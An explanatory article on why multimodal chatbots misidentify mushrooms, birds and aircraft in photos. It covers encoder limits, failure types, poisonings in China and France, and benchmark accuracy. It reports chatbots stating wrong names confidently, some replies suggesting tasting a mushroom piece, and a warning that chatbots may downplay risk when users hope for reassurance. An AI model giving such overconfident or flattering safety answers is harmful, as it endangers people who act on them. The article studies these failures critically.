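# Why chatbots confidently misidentify specialised objects in photos

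## What a photo identification requires and how a chatbot produces one

Fine-grained identification means naming an object's narrow category, such as its species, coin variant or aircraft model. Collectors, bird-watchers and mushroom pickers have long done this with field guides and reference books, and many people now do it by sending a photo to a general-purpose chatbot. Such a chatbot runs on a multimodal model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The task is hard because of look-alikes, which are different categories that a person or a program easily mistakes for the true one in a photo. Telling them apart depends on physical details called diagnostic features. These can be small, and some are on a part of the object that the camera did not face.

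### Two white mushrooms

In November 2026 the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked several specialists whether AI can identify poisonous mushrooms, after a family in Guizhou province fell ill from mushrooms that an AI tool had labelled non-toxic. Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* how one of them, Wang Shouxian, head of a research station for edible fungi, distinguishes a deadly white Amanita from the edible white termite mushroom. The Amanita is *Amanita exitialis*, the leading cause of mushroom deaths in China from 2019 to 2023 according to *Comprehensive Clinical Profile of Amanita exitialis Poisoning*. It has a ring around the stalk and a cup, called a volva, at the foot. The termite mushroom has no ring, and its stalk continues underground as a very long false root that reaches a termite nest. A poster from Hunan province's disease-control centre, *湖南6月野生蘑菇中毒红黄绿警示*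 (2024), describes the same marks on other deadly Amanitas as a hat, a skirt and a pair of boots.

The marks are less consistent in the field. Termite mushrooms typically have the long root, but *Three New Species and One New Record of Termitomyces from China* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, all-white species that may lack it, and a brownish one whose ring often breaks up and vanishes with age. The key to Chinese species in *Morphological and molecular analyses reveal two new species of Termitomyces* includes a cream-to-whitish termite mushroom with a ring. A missing ring doesn't rule out an Amanita either, according to First Nature's *Amanita genus*, so the ring alone is weak evidence in either direction. The cup is better evidence, but it is normally buried, so a photo of a mushroom still in the ground may show only a white cap, pale gills and a plain stalk, which could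 belong to either a termite mushroom or an Amanita.

### How an expert proceeds

An experienced identifier begins with the base of the mushroom, which the snapshot leaves out. In *The Genus Amanita*, an online guide with a key to 113 species in the United States and Canada, Kuo advises digging the mushroom out carefully with a pocket knife, because some of the important structures break easily. Kuo first checks whether the base swells, tapers or forms a root, and what tissue clings to it. Next, Kuo checks whether the mushroom has a ring and, if so, whether it is sturdy or fragile, and then turns to bruising, the colour and margin of the cap, smell, spores and the trees nearby.

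A key leads its user to a name through a series of either-or choices. For a white-capped Amanita from woods in eastern North America, which Kuo counts among the frustrating species, the first choices concern the cup, the ring and the colour of the cap. The next concern the region, whether the mushroom smells of garlic, and whether it grew in sand or soil. Later the user has to judge the thickness of the ring and the colour of the mature gills, put a drop of potassium hydroxide on the cap, and measure spores under a microscope. Good photos could settle the cup, the ring and the colours if somebody had dug the mushroom up first, but not the smell, the chemical reaction or the spores.

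People who identify mushrooms for the public ask for information that is missing from photos. The Fungus Federation of Santa Cruz's *photography for id purposes* explains that taxonomists find photos alone harder to work from than specimens, since they often need smell, taste, staining, touch or details of the habitat. Guidance from the University of Kentucky asks photographers for the underside of the cap and, if possible, a cross-section of a mushroom cut in half. Iowa State University Extension's *Tips for Collecting and Identifying Mushrooms* tells readers not to match their find against pictures, because this misidentifies the mushroom more often than not. It gives no figures for that, but the reasoning is sound, because matching pictures relies on overall likeness, which look-alikes share. Duffy, in *Toxic Fungi of Western North America*, notes that most look-alikes resemble each other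 only superficially, and that people make terrible errors when they skip close inspection in good light.

When the evidence doesn't settle the narrow category, the identifier abstains, either by declining to name it or by stopping at a broader one. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) collected bird photos from iNaturalist, a site where volunteers identify each other's observations. The community had identified these birds only to genus, and the discussion gave a reason, for instance that only the bird's call would settle the species. Stopping at a broader category is less useful for the white mushrooms. Amanitas and termite mushrooms belong to different families, so the narrowest group that contains both is the order Agaricales, which includes most gilled mushrooms and is too broad to help anyone decide whether to eat them. The useful reply to the snapshot is to name both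 candidates and ask for a picture of the base.

### From photo to name

A multimodal model typically has three parts: an image encoder, a lightweight adapter and a language model (*Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, 2025). Companies publish little about how the leading closed chatbots work internally, so most of what researchers know comes from open models.

The software first resizes the photo. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, found that most of the open models they tested used a version of OpenAI's CLIP encoder that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. That is about 113,000 pixels, whereas a phone photo may have twelve million. The software then cuts the image into square patches. An image of height H and width W gives (H/P) × (W/P) patches, where P is the width of a patch in pixels. For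 this encoder P is 14, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 patches. If the white mushroom fills half the height of the frame, or 168 pixels, and the ring takes up a twentieth of that, the ring is about 8 pixels deep, which is less than a single patch. Newer encoders reduce this loss of detail. The one in *FineViT* (2026), for example, trains on images at their native, high resolution.

The vision encoder turns the pixels into visual features, which are long lists of numbers. Developers build many encoders, including CLIP, through contrastive training. They feed in images with captions and adjust the encoder until matching pairs lie close together and mismatched ones far apart. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the image's list of numbers, u, and the caption's, v, which is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). An encoder trained this way can classify a photo by itself, by scoring it against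 one caption for each candidate name. *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?* (Zhang, Unell and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a photo of a fish that scores 0.84 for "tench", 0.83 for "salmon" and 0.46 for "catfish", so the encoder picks tench by a margin of 0.01. Each score compares the whole image with a whole caption, without separate scores for parts such as a fish's fins or a mushroom's ring.

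In a chatbot, a connector, usually a single layer or a small neural network, converts the visual features into a form the language model can process. The language model receives a sequence of visual tokens alongside the tokens of the user's question. Each visual token is a set of numbers that represents a small patch of the image.

The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes p(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎, y), the probability of the next token xₜ given the text so far, x₍<ₜ₎, and the image y (notation from Zhang and colleagues). It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole name is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Developers typically train the system in two stages, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as captioning large numbers of images and then learning from curated instructions.

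This sequence does not require the model to check a feature before it writes a name. Someone using Kuo's key must decide whether the mushroom has a ring before reaching a species, but the multimodal model can produce "white termite mushroom" as soon as those words are likely enough, whether because of the white cap, the forest floor or a phrase in the question. If an explanation follows, such as "note the absence of a ring", the model generates it from text that already contains the name. Many current chatbots write out some reasoning first, which can include looking for the ring, but the same next-token process produces that reasoning, and no separate step compares it with the pixels.

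The specialists in the CCTV report describe AI identification as a search for the most similar labelled photos, followed by a lookup of whether that species is toxic. That fits a dedicated recognition app better than a chatbot, which has no photo database to consult unless its makers attach one. But their complaint that such a system relies on visual similarity applies to chatbots too.

The confident tone comes from the same process. Stated confidence, the certainty expressed in the answer in words or as a number, is also text that the language model generates token by token. It can differ from token probability, which is the probability the model assigns internally to the words of its answer and which users seldom see. A model might give "termite mushroom" a probability of 0.55 and "Amanita" 0.40, and still write "This is a white termite mushroom" without a hedge, because the sentence includes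 only the chosen name. Either kind of confidence can be well or badly calibrated. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence are right.

### Four errors behind one wrong name

Suppose the chatbot answers "white termite mushroom" and the specimen is the Amanita. At least four different failures could have produced that sentence, and the user cannot tell from the reply which one did. (A chatbot can also name the mushroom correctly and be wrong about whether it is edible, but that is an error of fact, not of identification.)

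One possibility is that the photo showed the ring, but the detail was lost because resizing blurred it away or the encoder failed to preserve it. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) caused this kind of loss deliberately. They took images whose subject a model recognised and added increasing amounts of blur, noise, compression and down-sampling until recognition failed. Because the model had recognised the clean image, the damage explains the failure. Vo and colleagues point out, however, that this artificial damage may not stand in for odd viewpoints, cropping or something blocking the view.

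The model may also not know the name. In that case, the visual tokens carry the difference, but the model has no reliable link from that appearance to a name. To find out what the tokens carry, researchers use a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal features. On flower photos, Zhang and colleagues found that the model's written answers gave the right name about 6% of the time, while a probe on its last layer did so 94.5% of the time. The probe learns from labelled examples, so its score shows that the information is present, not that the model can put a name to it. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports a similar gap for dog breeds in the LLaVA family of open models, and offers as a reason that only about 1,100 of the 665,000 examples in LLaVA's fine-tuning data (0.17%) concerned dog breeds.

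Vo and colleagues test for a known name more directly, by asking the model whether the image shows the true species and then asking the same about three others. They count the species as recognised only if the model answers yes to the true species and no to the other three. Across four open models, between 6% and 26% of the plant and animal questions failed this check. The true share is probably higher for look-alikes, because the three wrong names are picked at random from the same broad type, such as other mammals when the photo shows a mammal. A model could pass the check on a photo of the termite mushroom and still answer yes if asked whether it shows the Amanita.

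The model may also fail to use a detail that was available to it. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, a paper from September 2026, looks at cases where researchers altered an image and the answer hardly changed. Linear probes on the vision encoders of six multimodal models told altered images from clean ones with an accuracy of 0.72 to 0.79, where chance is 0.5. The rate at which the models' answers changed was 0.66 to 0.71 lower, so the answers almost never changed. The sample was only 83 images, all chosen because one of the six models had barely reacted to them. Detecting that an image has been altered is also not the same as identifying a detail such as a ring on a stalk. Still, the encoders had registered a difference that the answers did not reflect, and a sharper photo would not have helped.

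The last possibility is that the photo is unanswerable, meaning that it lacks the evidence needed to identify the narrow category. The photo of the white mushroom with its base in the soil is unanswerable if nothing else visible rules out either candidate. Even with a perfect encoder and complete knowledge of fungi, a chatbot could not tell which of the two names was right. It might still give the right one by luck, and its reply would read the same as one based on evidence.

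These failures can occur together. A ring half blurred by resizing may belong to a species with few photos in the training data. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with direct tests of their visual features and found the causes intertwined. Vo and colleagues stress that their own labels record which test a model failed, not what caused the failure. The cause matters in practice because the remedies differ. A closer photo can restore a lost ring, but it won't help if the model never learned the species' name, and someone has to dig up a buried cup before a photo can show it.

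## Reported cases of harm and what they show

In 2026, Chinese media reported several poisonings in which people had eaten wild mushrooms that an AI tool identified as non-toxic. French specialists suspect that AI identification also caused a jump in cases in France that autumn. People fell seriously ill, but the reports rarely contain enough detail to show which step of the identification failed or how much the AI tool contributed. Small tests on photos of known species provide some of the missing information.

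### Poisonings in China

All three members of the Guizhou family whose case prompted the CCTV report fell ill in July, according to Zhang and Hu. The same month, *AI时代的红利？多人被AI误导食用毒蘑菇进了ICU*, an article on the technology news site 快科技 (2026), described a family in Wuhan who had also cooked wild mushrooms on an AI tool's advice. They all had vomiting and diarrhoea, and a nine-year-old developed liver failure and spent days in intensive care before the danger passed. *AI识别蘑菇的准确率有多高？*, a self-published article by 街巷攻略 (2026) on the portal Sina, reports that the mushroom contained amatoxins, the liver poisons found in the death cap and some of its relatives.

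A man in Zhejiang province also ate mushrooms that an AI tool had labelled safe. He ended up in intensive care with acute kidney failure and a breakdown of muscle tissue, according to *用AI鉴别毒蘑菇，结果人进了ICU……AI为啥会掉链子？* (2026) by the fact-checking account 杭州辟谣. 街巷攻略 describes what is probably the same man and reports that his blood contained 28,771 units per litre of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks out of damaged muscle. That is more than a hundred times the normal level.

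Only one dispute involved a named chatbot. In early June, the warning "don't trust mushrooms identified by Doubao" trended on Chinese social media. Users said that Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's creator ByteDance, had misjudged a mushroom and that somebody had been poisoned as a result. Li Liang, a vice-president of ByteDance's Douyin Group, replied that AI is still developing and that its answers on personal safety are for reference only. In the reply as Dong (2026) reports it in the Zhejiang Daily column *AI辨菇，当心一键中毒*, Li neither admitted nor disputed the misidentification. The column also mentions twelve people poisoned by foraged mushrooms in Shenzhen within two weeks, and a senior doctor who fell ill in Yunnan, but Dong does not connect any of them with AI.

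By July, disease-control offices in several places had told the public not to use AI tools to decide whether a wild mushroom is edible, according to 宜良之窗's *食品安全丨被AI识图误导，食用有毒菌后进ICU……遇事不决问AI？* (2026). The known AI cases are few compared with the more than 2,100 mushroom-poisoning patients China counted in 2025, a total reported in Whitworth's *China records spike in mushroom poisoning cases with more than 2,100 patients* (2026). Incidents and patients reached a six-year high that year, while deaths were the lowest of the period. The totals don't show how many patients had asked an AI tool, so it is unclear from them whether the problem is wider than the known cases.

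The accounts of the Guizhou, Wuhan and Zhejiang cases also leave out the name that the AI tool gave and report only its verdict, "non-toxic". The tool may have mistaken a poisonous mushroom for an edible look-alike, or it may have named the species correctly and got its toxicity wrong. Without the photos, nobody can tell whether they showed the diagnostic features. Wang Shouxian, the mushroom specialist in Zhang and Hu's report, describes a poisonous species that closely resembles the oyster mushroom but glows at night, a feature that an ordinary daylight photo would not show.

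### The French suspicion

In November 2026, French poison-monitoring specialists warned of a jump in mushroom poisonings and said they suspected that people had used AI to identify the species (Yang, 2026, *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*). The Bordeaux poison centre recorded 211 cases in Nouvelle-Aquitaine in October 2026, up from 74 in October 2025 (Leduc, 2026, *Cueillette de champignons*). Its head, Magali Labadie, wants people to stop using identification software to check what they have picked. Nationally, the health and food safety agency Anses had counted 700 cases since September by 21 October, when Landais (2026), in *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre*, advised radio listeners not to ask ChatGPT whether their mushrooms were edible.

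Anses advises people not to eat any mushroom identified with a smartphone recognition app, because the risk of error is high. That advice predates any proof about the 2026 cases and doesn't depend on it. A medical review, *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (2026), takes the same position and adds that false reassurance from an app may also delay a visit to a doctor. Both sources discuss recognition apps, but their reasoning applies at least as well to a chatbot that answers in fluent sentences.

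Leduc's headline goes further and blames AI for the outbreak. The Bordeaux count doesn't support that, because it shows how many people fell ill but not how many of them had consulted an AI tool. Specialists had similarly suspected recognition apps a year earlier, but Coucke-Haddad (2025), in *Hausse des intoxications avec les champignons*, noted other possible explanations for the rise. More people pick mushrooms in a good season, so there are more mistakes whether or not they use their phones.

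People had also become much quicker to call a poison centre. Since the summer of 2026, thousands of people alarmed by AI answers to questions such as whether eating mould is serious have been overloading French centres' phone lines, according to Boursorama's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave ?* (2026). Jonniaux reported in *À cause de l'IA, les centres antipoison sont saturés* (2026) that activity at some centres has doubled since Google's AI Overviews arrived in France, often because of calls about very minor concerns. Korvaul (2026), in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?*, puts the largest increase in calls at 140%, or 2.4 times the earlier level. Mushroom cases in Nouvelle-Aquitaine rose to about 2.9 times their earlier level. If people with a mild stomach ache after eating mushrooms now call when they would once have waited, part of the rise in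 mushroom cases is a change in reporting. The size of that part is unknown, since the 140% is a maximum across centres and covers calls of every kind. AI would still have played a role, but by frightening people rather than reassuring them.

Some mushroom cases have nothing to do with identification. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification* (2026) reports that the poison centre in the Australian state of Victoria took more than 400 calls about mushroom exposures in 2025. Nearly half concerned children under five, who would not have used a chatbot to identify the mushroom.

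To show a link between AI use and poisoning, investigators would have to ask both poisoned pickers and pickers who ate their finds without harm how they identified them. Suppose 40 of 100 poisoned pickers had relied on AI, compared with 10 of 100 unharmed ones. The odds of AI use would be 40/60 in the first group and 10/90 in the second, an odds ratio of 6. If 40 of the unharmed pickers had also relied on AI, the ratio would be 1, and the 40 poisonings would not be evidence that AI use raises the risk. Investigators would have to interpret even a ratio of 6 cautiously, because beginners probably use AI more than experienced pickers do and would make more mistakes even without it.

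Reports of harm from identification software predate today's chatbots. Hunter (2024) reported in the Washington Post that a man in Ohio became seriously ill in 2022 after an app misidentified poisonous mushrooms. *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (2023) describes a rise in poisonings in Victoria after apps identified poisonous species as edible. That account is closer to evidence than the French suspicion because the app's mistake was known in these cases.

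### A poisonous crab, and the cases nobody reports

An AI identification can also prevent harm. A Hong Kong woman, whom 杭州辟谣 calls Ms Yang, found a small, unfamiliar crab in a dish of cooked seafood and asked an AI tool about it. The tool identified it as a highly poisonous species, and she threw the whole dish away.

Besides its outcome, this case differs from the mushroom cases because Ms Yang was already suspicious, and if "poisonous" had been the wrong answer, she would only have missed a dinner. The same answer about a harmless crab would have led to the same story, unless somebody checked the species afterwards. A wrong answer of "safe" comes to light when someone ends up in hospital, whereas a false alarm usually goes unnoticed.

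Correct identifications are even less likely to reach a newspaper. Many people now seem to ask a chatbot before they ask an expert. In *Foraging and AI*, the foraging teacher chaoticforager says that acquaintances who used to send a photo and ask whether they could eat something now often add what ChatGPT called it. If the teacher corrects the name in time, no poison centre hears about the error. Mistakes about other objects are even less likely to be recorded. A collector who sells a scarce coin variant at the price of a common one because a chatbot confused the two may never find out. News cases therefore can't provide an error rate, because both the total number of identifications and the number of errors that did no visible damage are unknown.

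### Tests on photos of known species

A test with known answers can give an error rate. Earlier tests mostly covered dedicated apps. In the Australian comparison, three researchers ran three apps on photos of 78 specimens that people had sent to the poison centre and the botanic gardens in 2020 and 2021, and an expert mycologist confirmed the species. The apps identified the poisonous mushrooms correctly only 30% to 44% of the time. Because the photos came from people who wanted an answer, they reflect ordinary use better than well-composed pictures from a field guide.

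A newer study in the journal npj Science of Food tested 12 identification tools on more than 100 photos of almost 60 species. The best tool was wrong nearly one time in seven and the worst more than nine times in ten, and one identified a mushroom as an apple, according to *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*. Snake apps did no better in a brief trial with 24 photos, reported in *Digital Health Apps and Web-Based Platforms* (2026). One app named two snakes correctly and wrongly labelled ten as non-venomous.

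Results like these depend heavily on which species the tester picks. In *The Best Fungi Identificaton Apps*, the naturalist Common (2026) tried six apps on ten British fungi. Common suspects that an earlier comparison of plant apps rated them too generously because most of the plants were easy to identify.

The most detailed of these tests on named chatbots come from the company Quesma, which published two on its blog in September 2026. The first used 1,040 photos of 55 edible and poisonous mushroom species from a Danish citizen-science collection whose labels experts had verified. The models had to return five Latin names and nothing else. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash were the most accurate, but they misidentified around 12% of the poisonous mushrooms as edible species. Qwen3.8 27B, a smaller model, did so for over a third. Together, the models mistook the death cap for an edible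 species 17% of the time and the fool's funnel, a deadly pale mushroom that grows in grass, 49% of the time. No species had more than about 20 photos, so the figure for any one species could change considerably with a different set. The collection is also public, so some of the photos may have been in the models' training data, which would make the results too favourable.

A model forced to answer in Latin names cannot hedge, so for the second test Quesma let nine models answer freely about 360 photos of 19 poisonous species. Overall, the names were no more accurate, and GPT-6 Astra's were correct 32% of the time, compared with 54% under the forced format. But the models now almost always added a warning. Among the 3,240 answers, Quesma found only one that presented a poisonous mushroom as an edible species without any warning. It counted four other serious errors, by Claude Fable 5.1 and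 Claude Sonnet 5, in answers that included some caution.

Quesma printed eight chatbot replies to a photo of a brown roll-rim, a deadly mushroom, an example it had picked for effect. All eight named an edible species, and seven told the user not to eat it. The only reply without that warning came from Gemini 3.8 Flash, which called the mushroom a shiitake. Shiitake grow on wood, but the model explained that they sometimes appear to grow from soil because the wood is buried. For a photo of a death cap taken from above, several models suggested a brittlegill, a group with many edible species. Two of those replies listed tasting a tiny piece and spitting it out as one way to check, though they also advised against eating the mushroom based on a photo.

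Warnings that appear with almost every answer reveal little about whether a particular answer is wrong. GPT-6 Astra's answers included a request for more evidence, such as a picture of the underside, every time its guess was wrong, but also 88% of the time when it was right. Such a request is useful because it tells the user that the photo is not enough, but it doesn't show whether the name is likely to be wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash's answers included a request in 81% of the wrong cases and 32% of the right ones. Its requests are a better sign of error, but about a fifth of its wrong names came without one.

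In a smaller check, 杭州辟谣 gave one mushroom photo to several unnamed AI tools. Some called it poisonous, some named only a genus and some explained how to identify it, but every reply included a safety notice. This is hard to reconcile with the unqualified "non-toxic" in the news cases. The poisoned families may have used other tools or older versions, or remembered only the "non-toxic" part of the reply. They may also have asked a different question. Quesma asked what the mushroom was, but someone who has already picked mushrooms is more likely to ask whether they are safe to eat. 快科技 warns that a chatbot may play down the risk when the user clearly hopes the answer is yes.

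## How accuracy falls as the categories become narrower

Quesma asked models only for the species in its mushroom tests, so the results don't show how much better the models would have done with a broader question. Researchers measure this by asking about the same photos at several levels, for instance whether the object is a bird, whether it is an albatross and whether it is a black-footed albatross. Accuracy falls as the categories get narrower, most steeply at the last step. The size of the fall is harder to establish, because scores also depend on the form of the question, the wrong answers offered as choices and the accuracy of the labels.

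### From bird to black-footed albatross

FG-BMK, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) by Yu and colleagues, covers several of these levels. Its expanded version of June 2026 has 1.01 million questions about 280,000 images from 13 existing datasets. The images show birds, dogs, cars, aircraft, food, clothes and other subjects, including skin conditions and aircraft seen from above. Some tasks examine a model's visual features directly, without text. The others are written questions about either a detail, such as the colour of a bird's wing, or the object's name. A program generates these questions from the datasets' labels using fixed templates.

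The wrong answers in the naming questions come from the same larger group as the right one. For biological class, the options are as different as birds and insects. For genus, the wrong answers for an albatross are other kinds of bird, such as a gull. For species, they belong to the same genus, so the black-footed albatross is a wrong answer for a Laysan albatross.

Yu and colleagues tested InternVL3, an open multimodal model, on these questions using photos from CUB-200-2011, which covers 200 kinds of bird. On multiple-choice questions, the model was right 99.8% of the time at class level, 90.8% at genus level and 61.2% at species level. On yes-or-no questions about the species, it scored 62.5%, a weak result because always answering yes would score 50% if half of the proposed names were correct. Rewording the questions with ten human-written templates changed multiple-choice accuracy at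 species level by only about one point.

The closed models GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also lost accuracy as the categories became narrower, both on these birds and on iNat2021, a collection with 10,000 species.

As the names in this test become narrower, the wrong answers also look more like the right one. A species question with a black-footed albatross, a hummingbird and a penguin as its options would be about as easy as a question about broad groups. The drop in accuracy from 90.8% to 61.2% therefore measures how well the model tells look-alikes apart, which is what a mushroom picker or a coin collector needs, more than how many species names it knows.

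### Comparison with specialised classifiers

Some image classifiers recognise only one kind of object, such as aircraft. Yu and colleagues compared the best published classifiers of this type with multimodal models that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on photos from the same collections. The multimodal models had to write the object's name without a list of options.

| Photos | Fine-tuned multimodal model | Specialised classifier | Gap in points |
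|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 95.3% | 98.6% | 3.3 |
| Cars | 90.6% | 97.1% | 6.5 |
| Birds | 85.6% | 93.1% | 7.5 |
| Dogs | 86.5% | 97.3% | 10.8 |
| Aircraft | 66.2% | 95.4% | 29.2 |

The models had been fine-tuned on labelled examples of these categories, so unfamiliar names alone can't explain the gap. Aircraft are hard to classify because variants of one plane can look nearly identical. The Boeing 737-700 and 737-800, for example, differ mainly in fuselage length. Yu and colleagues suggest that specialised classifiers do better partly because many have components, absent from the standard multimodal design, that gather detail from small regions of the image.

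The multimodal scores in this comparison match those of LLaVA-1.5, an early open model with seven billion parameters, and today's best models may come closer. The aircraft result isn't unique to LLaVA, though. Yu and colleagues also trained a version of InternVL on fine-grained photos in three ways, and its accuracy on aircraft was between 66% and 69%.

A specialised classifier also has an easier task in one respect, because it chooses from a fixed list. The aircraft classifier always returns one of the 100 variants in its training data, even when the photo shows a variant that isn't among them.

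### How the question format changes the score

Researchers test whether models can name objects in three main ways. In multiple choice, the model picks from a few names, usually four. With a closed list, it picks from every name in the dataset, which can mean hundreds or thousands. An open question offers no names and is closest to sending a chatbot a photo and asking what it shows. A blind guess is right 25% of the time with four options and 0.5% of the time with a list of 200.

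The choice of wrong options also has a large effect on accuracy. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on ImageNet, a widely used collection of photos in 1,000 categories of objects and animals. They showed GPT-4o one photo from each of 625 categories and offered four names for each. When the three wrong names were random, GPT-4o chose ImageNet's label 99.6% of the time. Its score fell to 90.7% when the wrong names were ones that EVA-02, a conventional image classifier, tends to confuse with the right one. They report that such look-alike options lower scores by 10 to 15 points across models.

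Picking wrong options whose names resemble the right one works less well. GPT-4o still scored 95.9% with these, because objects with similar names can look different. For "lens cap", the nearest names were "swimming cap", "bottle cap" and "shower cap", which a model can easily rule out. A test can therefore appear to use difficult options even when none of them look like the right answer.

When GPT-4o had to choose from all 1,000 names, it scored 74.7% on the same photos, a 25-point difference caused by the format alone.

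Closed lists have a drawback too, because models sometimes give a name that isn't on the list. On the full set of 31,250 photos, GPT-4o did this 5.3% of the time and the open model LLaVA-OneVision 26.8%. Earlier tests counted all such answers as wrong. Kisel and colleagues instead replaced each one with the listed name closest to it in meaning, as judged by a text encoder. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4% to 52.7%. The model reached 62.0% when it answered an open question and the encoder matched its answer to the list. GPT-4o did better with the closed list, scoring 76.4% after replacement and 70.9% on open questions. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the format.

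Sending several photos at once can also distort the score. When Kisel and colleagues sent GPT-4o ten photos at a time, it scored 75.8% if the photos were a random mixture and 86.0% if all ten came from the same category. The model often gave every photo in a batch the same label, which helps when the photos all belong to one category but wouldn't help someone who photographs a basket of mixed mushrooms.

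### What happens when the model answers freely

Open questions are the most realistic format but the hardest to score, because the reply may be a whole paragraph or use a name that differs from the dataset's. In *You May Speak Freely*, Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025) handled this in two steps. They first asked the model a question such as "What is the species of bird in this image?" with no limits on its reply. They then gave the same model that reply, without the photo, and asked which name on the dataset's list it indicated, using software that allowed only listed names as answers. They averaged the results over 15 versions of each question to even out the effects of phrasing.

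Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 were more accurate when they could answer freely than when the software forced them to produce a listed name straight away. On the 200 kinds of bird in CUB-200-2011, answering freely raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 40.1% to 59.9% and InternVL3's from 11.3% to 18.5%.

Even the better figures are below the multiple-choice scores that Yu and colleagues report on the same collections with models of similar size. The comparison is approximate because the two teams' methods also differ in other ways, but the differences in scores are large.

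| Model and photos | Multiple choice (Yu and colleagues) | Free answer, then extraction (Lawrence and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, birds | 74.0% | 59.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, aircraft | 94.8% | 61.5% |
| InternVL3, birds | 61.2% | 18.5% |
| InternVL3, aircraft | 85.5% | 21.7% |

A user who reads that a model identifies aircraft with 95% accuracy would be badly misled if the figure came from a multiple-choice test, because the options help the model. In FG-BMK's species questions, the options reveal the bird's genus, and the model only has to recognise the right name rather than produce it.

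Accuracy also falls at species level in free-form answers. When InternVL3 named the wrong species, it still had the right genus 60.4% of the time. Adding these to its correct answers gives about 68% accuracy for genus, compared with 18.5% for species. For Qwen2.5-VL, the same calculation gives about 86% and 59.9%. Most wrong answers therefore named a close relative of the right bird, which makes them plausible and hard for a beginner to catch.

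Accuracy was also lower on collections with more species. Qwen2.5-VL's score fell from 59.9% with 200 kinds of bird to 50.2% with 555 and 25.9% with 1,486. The photos also differ between these collections, so the number of kinds may not account for the whole decline.

The extraction step may make the scores slightly too high. In a sample that people checked by hand, about 35% of the free replies contained no name from the dataset's list. Lawrence and colleagues suspect that the extraction step turned many of these into correct answers. For example, one reply was "Glaucous Gull" where the list has "Glaucous-winged Gull". Those are different species, so a method that accepts small differences in wording can also accept the confusion that a fine-grained test is supposed to detect. The same risk applies when Kisel and colleagues replace an answer with the closest name on the list.

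Asking for a short reply made the models less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on birds dropped from 59.9% to 47.7% when the question told it to answer with the species only, even with the extraction step. Quesma found the reverse for GPT-6 Astra, which named more mushrooms correctly when it had to return only Latin names. The two results may be compatible, because Lawrence and colleagues always converted a vague reply into a definite name, whereas a chatbot's user is left with the vague reply. They also tested only open models with 8 to 11 billion parameters, which may respond to instructions differently from a much larger one.

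### Errors in the labels

A test can also mark a correct answer as wrong because the label is wrong. Checks of ImageNet's validation set, which researchers use for testing, found errors in about 20% of the labels, and 15% to 21% of the photos show objects from more than one category. Kisel and colleagues later relabelled 31,250 photos from this set, covering 625 categories, and allowed several labels per photo. The original label was not among the new ones for 9.6% of the photos, and another 4.3% showed nothing from any ImageNet category.

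With the corrected labels, all five multimodal models scored higher. PaliGemma 2 gained the most, 10.8 points, and GPT-4o gained the least, 6.0 points, rising from 76.4% to 82.4%. EVA-02, which had been trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90%, so its lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7. A classifier trained on a dataset can learn its labelling patterns, including mistakes, and repeating those mistakes is scored as correct until the test labels are fixed.

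The correction has its own weaknesses. Kisel and colleagues count any answer as correct for photos without a valid label, but this matters little. Leaving those photos out would lower GPT-4o's corrected score only to 81.6% and widen its gap to EVA-02 to about 8 points. More seriously, the annotators saw a model's top 20 suggestions while they worked, which could have steered them towards names that models tend to give. The new labels also contain errors. In a second check of photos where the old and new labels disagreed, annotators accepted or added GPT-4o's answer in about half of the cases where it had given a valid name that differed from the new label.

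Kisel and colleagues conclude that bad labels and flawed tests account for much of the reported weakness of multimodal models at classification. Their evidence supports this for everyday objects such as laptops and suspension bridges. Their evidence is much weaker for categories that look alike, because the 375 categories they left out are mainly wild animals that non-experts can't label reliably. They kept the dog breeds and the species that are easy to tell apart.

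A small check on difficult animals used 159 photos of weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets that an expert had relabelled. ImageNet's original labels were right for only 70% of these, so even a perfect identifier would have scored 70% against them. With the expert's labels, GPT-4o's score on the closed list rose from 64.2% to 84.3%, ahead of EVA-02 at 80.5%.

GPT-4o scored well overall despite recognising only 5 of the 28 polecats, the wild ancestors of ferrets, because the set contained more than twice as many domestic ferrets and it recognised all 65. It probably called most of the other polecats ferrets. EVA-02 recognised 23 of the polecats and 39 of the ferrets. Kisel and colleagues describe the two animals as extremely hard to distinguish and note that people often go by the surroundings rather than the animal. If the set had contained equal numbers of each, the same recognition rates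 would have averaged 59% for GPT-4o and 71% for EVA-02.

Label errors are unlikely to explain InternVL3's score of 61.2% on bird species. Some of the bird labels may be wrong, and these errors would lower the species score more than the genus score, because a wrong label probably names a similar species. But a specialised classifier scores 93.1% on the same collection. It could learn consistent errors from its training photos, such as one species regularly labelled as another, but it couldn't predict random ones, so it couldn't score that high if close to 39% of the labels were randomly wrong.

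### Scores of recent models

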